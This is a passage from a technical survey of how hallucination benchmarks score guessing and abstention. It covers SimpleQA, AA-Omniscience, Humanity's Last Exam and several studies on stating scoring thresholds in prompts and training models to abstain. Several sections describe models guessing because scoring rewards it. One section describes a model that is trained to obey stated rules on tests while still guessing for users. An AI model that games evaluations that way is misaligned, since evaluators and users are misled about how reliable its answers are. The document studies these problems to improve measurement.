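The F-score still encourages guessing. An extra answer with probability p of being right adds an expected 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so on a large test it should raise the score if p is more than half the current F-score. That threshold can never exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest systems, which gives them the most reason to guess. For GPT-5-mini, it is only about 12%. When Kalai and colleagues told the model to guess, its extra answers were right about 9% of the time, just below the threshold, and its F-score slipped to 22.0%.

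In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of the original SimpleQA questions, chosen after they removed duplicates and corrected faulty reference answers. These changes make the results more trustworthy, but the F-score has the same weakness on the new set.

Jackson and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues also suggested scoring each answer with an explicit penalty for errors. AA-Omniscience adopted that idea with a penalty of 1.

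### CRAG's half points

CRAG gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. "I don't know," an empty reply and a request for clarification all count as missing, so a system that always abstains scores 0.

An error loses as many points as a perfect answer gains, so the usual 50% threshold applies when an answer will be either perfect or wrong. If an answer can be acceptable at best, it gains only half a point, so its chance of being acceptable has to exceed two thirds.

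The half points can also make a vague answer score higher than an exact one. Suppose a system is 60% sure of an exact date but 90% sure of the year, and the grader would accept the year for half a point. The exact date has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the year has 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. A user may also prefer the year, since a correct year is more useful than a wrong date. But the grader has to judge which answers are acceptable, and a lenient one could give half credit to answers too vague to be useful.

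### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

In Humanity's Last Exam, the evaluator prompts the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. To compute the calibration error, the evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The evaluator then squares the gaps, averages them in proportion to group size, and takes the square root. If the gap is 10 points for 80 answers and 60 points for the other 20, the calibration error is about 28 points, higher than the plain average of 20 because squaring gives more weight to the large gap.

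Calibration error is a poor guide to how many false answers a model gives. A model that gets 10 of 100 questions right and always states 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but it gives 90 wrong answers. A model that gets 60 right and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 30 points, but it gives only 40 wrong answers. A model can get a calibration error near zero by estimating its overall accuracy on the test and stating that figure every time.

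The measure also handles abstentions badly. Under the official instructions, the grader records a confidence of 100% when a reply doesn't state one, so a bare "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from the creators of Humanity's Last Exam. According to the firm's account of its methods, it still asks models for a confidence score but ranks them by accuracy alone.

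### AbstentionBench and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench combines 20 data sets of questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Its main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. AbstentionBench reports that training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average.

A system that declines every question has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without the results for answerable questions. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, only partly solves this problem. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a system abstains on 70 of the unanswerable ones and 40 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 70% and its precision is 64%. A second system that always abstains has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The harmonic mean of recall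 and precision is 67% for both, even though the second system never answers anything. The evaluator should report how often a system declines answerable questions, which is 40% for the first system and 100% for the second.

A good result on this test also doesn't show that a model will abstain when it lacks the answer, which AA-Omniscience does test. A model may recognize a false premise and still make up a person's birthday.

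### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources. Jackson and colleagues then removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family.

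Models answer without web search or other tools. Their instructions are to give just the answer and to be clear if they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." The instructions don't include the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows them as well as one that answers when it is at least 50% sure, but the scoring favors the second.

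For c right, p partly right, i wrong and a unanswered questions, the three published measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100.

### A "hallucination rate" that is not selective risk

The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all replies that were not right, including abstentions. It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right one. Selective risk divides wrong answers by all answers given, right or wrong, and excludes abstentions, so the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders.

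| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 20 |
| Wrong | 16 | 20 |
| Unanswered | 16 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 25% |
| Selective risk | 19% | 50% |
| Net score | 52 | 0 |

System Q has half the hallucination rate of P, but its answers are more than twice as likely to be wrong.

In the first published results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The figures for GPT-5 at high effort were 39% and 81%. Haiku therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%, which gives a selective risk of about 58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5. The two models' answers were about equally likely to be wrong, even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times as high.

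The rate can also get worse when a model learns something. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 40, for a hallucination rate of 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 unanswered. The rate rises to 50%, even though the model makes the same number of errors and its selective risk has fallen from 17% to 11%.

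A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard of the original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Models of that size know few specialized facts, so it probably achieved this by declining almost every question.

Partly right answers complicate the comparison. They lower the hallucination rate because they are included in its denominator but not counted as errors. Selective risk depends on how they are counted. With 60 answers right, 10 partly right, 15 wrong and 15 questions unanswered, it is 20% if the partly right answers are left out, 18% if they count as acceptable and 29% if they count as errors. The selective risks given here for AA-Omniscience leave them out because the firm's headline figures don't include how many there were.

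### The launch results and the always-abstain baseline

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), put Claude 4.1 Opus first, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

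Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that no model behaved that way. The most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point per error. A system would then beat the program that always abstains if more than a third of its answers were right, instead of more than half.

That change would also alter the models' ranking. Haiku scores about −6 and GPT-5 about −10 when each error loses a full point, but GPT-5 leads with about 14 to Haiku's 5 when each error loses half a point.

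Larger models tended to have higher accuracy but not lower hallucination rates. No model led in all six subject areas, so the overall ranking may not hold for a particular use.

### The latest figures

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience replaced the original in October 2026. This table covers four leading models, using figures from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its announcement of Google's newest model, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, the selective risks, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are calculated from those figures. All figures are rounded.

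| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 24% |

All four score far above the always-abstain baseline, which would have beaten most models a year earlier. Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more right answers and about 20 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and Argon is better if it does more. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Argon scores about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

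Carbon's lead also depends on the penalty, and Opus 5.5 would overtake it if the penalty were below about 0.6 points per error. With 3,000 questions, chance alone can move these net scores by 2 or 3 points either way, so the gap between 48 and 46 is too small to show which model is better.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reported hallucination rates for two newer models at maximum effort, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, but the announcement's text gives no accuracy figure for Astra or Fable.

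A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. If it got 68% of the questions right, for example, it would have got 19% wrong, and its selective risk would be about 22%. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%. Without the accuracy figures, a reader can't tell whether the new model guesses more often or correctly answers more of the questions that the previous model declined.

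The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it replies, also needs to match. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, so more reasoning did not raise its score.

### Why the two versions cannot be mixed

Version 1.1 has half as many questions as the original. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. It also changed the grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. The firm warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

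Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that net scores were 2 points lower on average on version 1.1 than on the original version, with a median drop of 0.6. Some models' results changed much more. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 15%, an accuracy of 50% and a net score of 42 on the original version. A month later, its hallucination rate on version 1.1 was 4%, its accuracy 48% and its net score 46. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%.

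Corrections to the answer key may explain part of this, since a few faulty reference answers make up a large share of the errors counted against a model that makes few of its own.

Comparing rates across versions can reverse a conclusion. On version 1.1, Carbon's rate of 11% is almost three times Argon's, but it looks like an improvement when compared with Argon's 15% on the original version. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Argon.

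### When a right answer lowers the score

Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests that it uses to rank models. According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points, with up to 10 from accuracy and up to 5 from 1 minus the hallucination rate. The index doesn't use the net score.

A system that declines every question gets 5 of the 15 points because its hallucination rate is zero. A system that answers every question and is right half the time also gets 5, all for accuracy.

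The combination can penalize a right answer. Take a system with 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 unanswered questions, close to the figures for Fable 5.1. It earns 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for its hallucination rate, or 8.36 in total. If it correctly answers one of the 10 unanswered questions, it earns 6.90 and 1.45, or 8.35. The extra right answer shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, so the rate rises and the system loses slightly more points than it gains for accuracy. The effect is tiny, but a developer who wants a higher index score has no reason to make such a model answer more questions, even ones it is sure to get right. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a right answer always adds a point.

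### Abstention in developers' own reports

Developers publish their own results in system cards or model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives accuracy and a "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA, but it uses all questions as the denominator. The GPT-5 results quoted earlier from OpenAI's blog post, 22% right and 26% wrong, therefore give three different rates:

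| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions (OpenAI's hallucination rate) | 26 / 100 | 26% |
| All replies that were not right (the AA-Omniscience rate) | 26 / 78 | 33% |
| All answers given (selective risk) | 26 / 48 | 54% |

Readers can work out the other rates from OpenAI's two figures, since the unanswered share is whatever remains. The net score in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't by itself show how often the model abstained. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives only one figure for SimpleQA Verified, 72.1%, so readers can't tell whether the model declined the remaining questions or got them wrong.

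## Telling the model the scoring rule and testing whether it follows it

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into each question to test whether a model can adapt to a penalty for errors. They call a stated rule an open rubric and an unstated one a closed rubric.

In the experiment in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a line after the question states the scoring rule. For a correctness threshold of 75%, the line reads "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. For an ordinary accuracy test, it begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." Because the 75% line states the threshold, the model only has to estimate its chance of being right and compare the two. If the rule gave only the points, the model would also have to work out the threshold.

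A model that guesses to score well on accuracy tests with unstated scoring rules will also guess when answering users, because it can't distinguish their questions from test questions. If each question includes the scoring rule, the same model can guess when the rule favors guessing and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues conclude that accuracy is then "no longer at odds with humility." Their example is GPT-5-mini, which overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the question included an instruction to guess.

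### Four frontier models with the rule stated

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without one such method. In this method, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

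The table shows points per 100 questions, first without the mitigation and then with it.

| Model | L = 0, rule unstated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule unstated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

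When Gemini 3 Pro was not told the scoring rule, the mitigation cut its wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. The mitigation raised every model's score at both penalties when the rule was stated.

At L = 0, however, the mitigation worked differently because the rule was never to abstain. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of withholding both. A method that can only withhold answers could not have raised the score there. At L = 1, the mitigation helped whether or not the question stated the rule, so a penalty alone would have been enough to favor it. The advantage of the open rubric is that one system can do well under both rules.

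Stating the rule also helped without the mitigation. At L = 1, it raised scores by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 for Grok 4, and the gains were generally larger at higher penalties. In the next table, the stated-rule scores are those Moon quotes from the *Nature* paper. The other scores are calculated from the models' shares of right and wrong answers when the question didn't mention scoring.

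| Model | L = 3, unstated | L = 3, stated | L = 9, unstated | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −13 | −5 | −181 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | −83 | −31 | −347 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | −92 | −17 | −374 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −53 | −20 | −233 | −101 |

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough to reach the score of 0 they would have earned by always abstaining. At L = 9, fewer than one answer in ten should be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's score of −101 means that at least one in five of its answers was wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro's −150 means that at least one in four was.

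### What following a threshold requires

Moon, an independent researcher, argues that more abstention under an open rubric doesn't by itself show that a model is following the threshold. For a model to follow it and gain by doing so:

- abstaining has to be an available reply;
- the model has to compare the threshold with a probability of being right;
- the model needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to use it.

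Just naming the abstention reply in the prompt makes it an option, which can raise the abstention rate even if the number in the scoring rule has no effect on the model's behavior.

To separate these requirements, Moon tested 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The models were three versions each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, saved at successive stages of their later training. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, whose factual questions cover subjects from famous to obscure. When told the rule with t = 0.75, all 12 models scored below the always-abstain baseline, between −108 and −23 per 100 questions.

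Moon then added one line to the prompt, telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain." The table shows the average share of questions on which the 12 models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to a stricter 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who had tested only t = 0.75 with the line might have concluded that the models were cautious and were obeying a strict rule.

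At 93%, abstention has little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other open models, and in four of them abstention with the added line stayed between 38% and 66%, rising by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording also had large effects. At t = 0.75, the model abstained on 35% of questions with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. With no threshold and a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, it abstained on 55%. The added line both names the abstention reply and restricts the format, and Moon's design can't separate the effects of the two. But asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, so the length restriction probably didn't cause the increase.

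### Checking individual decisions

Averages can hide inconsistent decisions. If a model declines a question at t = 0.5 because it is less than 50% sure, it should also decline that question at t = 0.9. Without the added line, the models broke this pattern at least once across five thresholds on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Moon notes that some reversals could be noise, and that stating the threshold might change how sure a model is.

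With the added line, reversals were rare, so a model with very low confidence could have been following the rule. The released OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, which would be correct if its confidence was below 50% on every one of them. When Moon made it answer those questions, it was right on 32%, so many were worth answering if the model could have identified them. Across the 12 models, a confidence score put 46% of questions above the 50% threshold, and 71% of the answers to those were right, which suggests that models like OLMo 3 could have identified questions worth answering.

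### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of its own chance of being right. Moon tested this with a prompt that gave the model a question, its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give that answer or abstain.

If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. At 95% it should answer at both thresholds, and at 40% it should abstain at both. Moon measured how much the model's probability of answering fell from the lower threshold to the higher one in cases where the right decision changes, then subtracted the fall in cases where it stays the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

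The 12 models averaged 0.04. A model that responds gradually instead of switching sharply at the threshold would also score well below 1, but Moon calculates that one fairly gentle response would still score 0.22. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's decisions depended about as much on their own judgment of the answer as on the supplied probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate their use of the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mainly on the supplied probability but still barely responded to the threshold.

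When Moon removed the question and answer and presented the same choice abstractly, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. So some models can apply the rule to bare numbers but mostly fail to apply it when the prompt contains a real question. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question included. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points.

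Moon's evidence on how well the models chose which questions to decline is weaker. At the same coverage, the models' abstentions included about 7 more right answers per 100 than abstentions chosen by P(True), the score from asking a model whether its answer is true. A score from asking the model in advance whether it knew the answer did no better than the models' own decisions. The results of both comparisons changed with the grader and with how Moon handled answers that differed between prompts.

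### An attempt to train threshold-following

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the stated threshold, using about 2,300 trivia questions. Training used the rule at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, and the model learned to answer only when a confidence score exceeded the threshold. Moon then tested it at other thresholds too.

The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient t = 0.3, where, by its score, it should have answered about 68%. At t = 0.75, it answered 1%, but putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to more than 90%.

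In a second run with four thresholds, the model's coverage fell as the threshold rose, from 64% of questions at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also scored above the always-abstain baseline at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it had not seen in training. But at these new thresholds, its decisions always matched the rule for a neighboring training threshold at least as well as the rule for the stated one, and asking for a short reply again made it answer almost everything. This run also used 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds.

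Results were better for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training it with two thresholds raised its score at t = 0.75, a threshold not used in training, from −5 to +9 per 100 questions. These are small experiments with one training method, and the Qwen result comes from a single run. They show that training on a few thresholds doesn't reliably teach the general rule, but they don't show that training can't teach it.

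### Other studies of stated stakes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak response in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN," and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models still answered almost every question, and their abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The prompt also asked for the model's "best answer," which may have encouraged answering.

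Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty accurately but don't act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam support only part of this conclusion. Calibration error there ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points, mostly because the models overstated their confidence. If a model states 90% confidence and answers when the penalty is 5, its decision is consistent with that confidence, because the threshold for answering is 83%. The evidence of inconsistent decisions is strongest at a penalty of 100, where the threshold is about 99% and the same model should abstain.

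In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) looked for the step at which models fail. They gave older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated points. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. The models still abstained on only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble among four boxes under the same scoring, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. This agrees with Moon's finding that models handle the rule better in the abstract.

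Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate prompts, which asked the model to answer the question, estimate its confidence and decide whether answering was worthwhile. With an 8-point penalty for errors, GPT-4o's score on GPQA was −334 per 100 questions when the prompt didn't mention the points, −321 when it did, and −5 with the three prompts. Putting the three steps into one prompt did not reliably help. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved greatly with separate prompts but still scored below 0. The method made results worse when the penalty for errors was small, because the models abstained on questions where even a blind guess would have raised the expected score.

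The reward for abstaining may affect models more than the penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini how many points each outcome would earn and asked for its confidence. Whenever it abstained, they made it give its best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been right. The table shows four sets of points on PopQA, and its threshold column applies the general formula for a correctness threshold to each.

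| Right / wrong / abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers among those given | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 42% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 45% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 43% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | None: always abstain | 29% | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining a hundredfold made the model withhold many more answers, but it still gave 68% of its correct answers, even though abstaining would have earned more points than any answer could. Zong and colleagues therefore found a way to make the model more cautious, but the model was not calculating the best policy from the points.

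The full method, I-CALM, tells the model how many points each outcome earns, asks for its confidence and gives it a short list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Simply telling Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" when unsure made it abstain on 99.8% of PopQA questions. With I-CALM, it answered 45%. Without the request for confidence, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of questions instead of 56%, and its abstentions were less well targeted.

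Moon's thresholds are also rewards for abstaining, and raising them from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The hundredfold increase in I-CALM is also far larger than any change Moon tested.

Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found a clearer response to the threshold in large models. According to Moon's summary, these models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Moon also reports that the models' confidence predicted when they would abstain, and that changing one model's confidence changed whether it abstained. So confidence can influence abstention even when the model doesn't compare it accurately with the stated threshold.

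### How frontier and small models differ

The studies all found that models rarely adjust their abstention as far as the stated stakes require, but their results differ on how much models adjust. The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more at higher thresholds, which gained them many points. Moon gave the released versions of the four small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none of the models abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75.

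Scores alone may not show this difference. At L = 3, OLMo 3 scored −36 per 100 questions, close to GPT-5's −31 on the original SimpleQA. But OLMo 3 reached that score by declining 88% of the questions, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. The other three small models declined far fewer questions and scored between −195 and −247.

Larger models seem to follow the rule better. In the three families for which Moon tested two sizes, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. On the trivia questions at t = 0.75, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored +33 and the 7-billion version scored −80. However, Wang and colleagues found almost no response in some fairly capable models, so size can't be the whole explanation. Their prompt gave only the points, whereas the *Nature* prompt gave the threshold. This difference might matter, although Kalai and colleagues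 saw similar performance in a small trial that described the rule as a penalty.

None of these studies tested the models that led AA-Omniscience in late 2026. We don't yet know whether those models would become much more selective if they were told in the question that each error loses nine points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator who can't rely on the model to apply the threshold t can apply it in separate software that releases only the answers whose confidence score exceeds t. Raising the threshold then never increases coverage.

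This works only if the score is close to the actual probability that the answer is right. Moon used P(True), which was badly miscalibrated, and a threshold of 0.75 on the raw score gave −40 points per 100 questions. Moon then recalibrated it by taking questions with known answers, measuring how often answers with similar scores were right, and replacing each score with that frequency. Recalibration corrects the probabilities but doesn't make the score better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

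The table compares this external threshold with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The figures are averages over the 12 models, and scores are points per 100 questions under the matching error penalty.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered: model's own decision | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Questions answered: external threshold | 46% | 17% | 4% |
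| Accuracy of those answers: model's own decision | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy of those answers: external threshold | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Score: model's own decision | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| Score: external threshold | 18 | 5 | 1 |

The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because it let through many more answers. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9, the external threshold avoided a loss but gained almost nothing over always abstaining. A perfect selector, releasing every correct answer and no wrong ones, would have scored about 47 at every threshold. Better ranking would therefore help more than further recalibration.

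These results used questions from the same two data sets for recalibration and testing. When Moon recalibrated the score on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it failed. At t = 0.75, the software released 29% of the answers and scored about −26 per 100 questions, while the models' own decisions scored about +2. A score that meant a 75% chance of being right on TriviaQA meant a much lower chance on PopQA. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious. This did less harm, and the software still clearly beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5.

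An operator therefore needs labeled questions that resemble those users will ask, though not necessarily many. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the model scored −4 after recalibration on 100 labeled questions, +2 after 200, and +4 after all 2,540. Each answer also requires an extra query to get its confidence score.

Simpler versions work less well or less consistently. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to models' stated confidence without recalibrating that confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models but left them all below 0. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a cutoff on stated confidence at the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers given were wrong with the cutoff and 36% with I-CALM. I-CALM did better for Llama 3 8B, where 52% were wrong, compared with 57% for the cutoff.

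### Users rarely state a threshold

People seldom tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering, so closed rubrics are closer to real use, as Kalai and colleagues concede. They add that a closed test with suitable penalties could measure whether a model recognizes by itself how much harm an error would do, which an open rubric can't measure. Writing such a test is hard because someone has to decide how serious each error is.

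Wu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. A patient's record may describe other illnesses that make a mistake more dangerous, but it doesn't state a numerical penalty, such as 8 points, so a model or a person has to turn the description into a threshold.

The objection limits what a good result on an open rubric shows. A developer could train a model to follow a stated scoring rule on tests while it still guessed for users, who never state one. The test would then measure an ability that the product seldom uses. It would still help an operator who can state a threshold in the standing instructions for a medical or legal service. An evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users will experience also needs results from questions that don't mention scoring.

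### What an evaluator should report

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. Reporting the abstention rate requires results from several thresholds with identical wording, and from a run that offers the same abstention reply but states no rule. In Moon's study, that run would have shown that the added line alone raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

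The evaluator should also compare decisions question by question, because totals can hide inconsistent decisions. Suppose a model abstains on 30 of 100 questions at t = 0.5 and on 45 at t = 0.9. The total rises as it should, even if the model answers 12 of the original 30 at the stricter threshold and abstains on 27 new questions. The evaluator should report those 12 reversals. Repeating each prompt a few times would show how many are random.

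After the model abstains, the evaluator can make it guess, as Zong and colleagues did, and report how many of the withheld answers were right. The evaluator should also compare the score at each threshold with the always-abstain baseline and, if a confidence score is available, with the result of applying an external threshold calibrated on separate questions.

Researchers should report the exact prompt, preferably with results for a paraphrase and for an added request for brevity, because one harmless sentence undid the trained caution of OLMo 3. They should also report how they counted abstentions. For one of Moon's reasoning models, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" counted 1%.

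## Training a model to abstain under a scoring rule

A scoring rule in the prompt affects only the reply to that prompt, but developers can use the rule as a training reward, which changes the model itself. They usually do this with reinforcement learning on questions that a program can grade. The model writes several replies to each question, the program scores them, and training makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over many such comparisons, the model has to learn when an answer is worth giving.

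### From a score to a training signal

Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. The table shows each reward and how far it is from the group's average.

| Reply | Reward for right answers only | Difference from average | Reward with L = 3 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +2 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.125 | −3 | −2 |
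| Abstention | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +1 |

If only right answers earn a reward, training discourages abstentions as much as errors and reinforces lucky guesses. The models of Shi and colleagues learned to answer almost everything this way. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. With L = 3, the four attempts, one right and three wrong, average −2 points, so training favors abstaining. It would favor answering if more than 75% of the attempts were right.

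Terven and colleagues trained three open models with each kind of reward and scored them at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 on two sets of factual questions. The models with three rewards scored 13 to 45 points more per 100 questions on the centered scale, but only one of their six scores was above the always-abstain baseline.

### One model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 2,538 of the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset.

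| L in training | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

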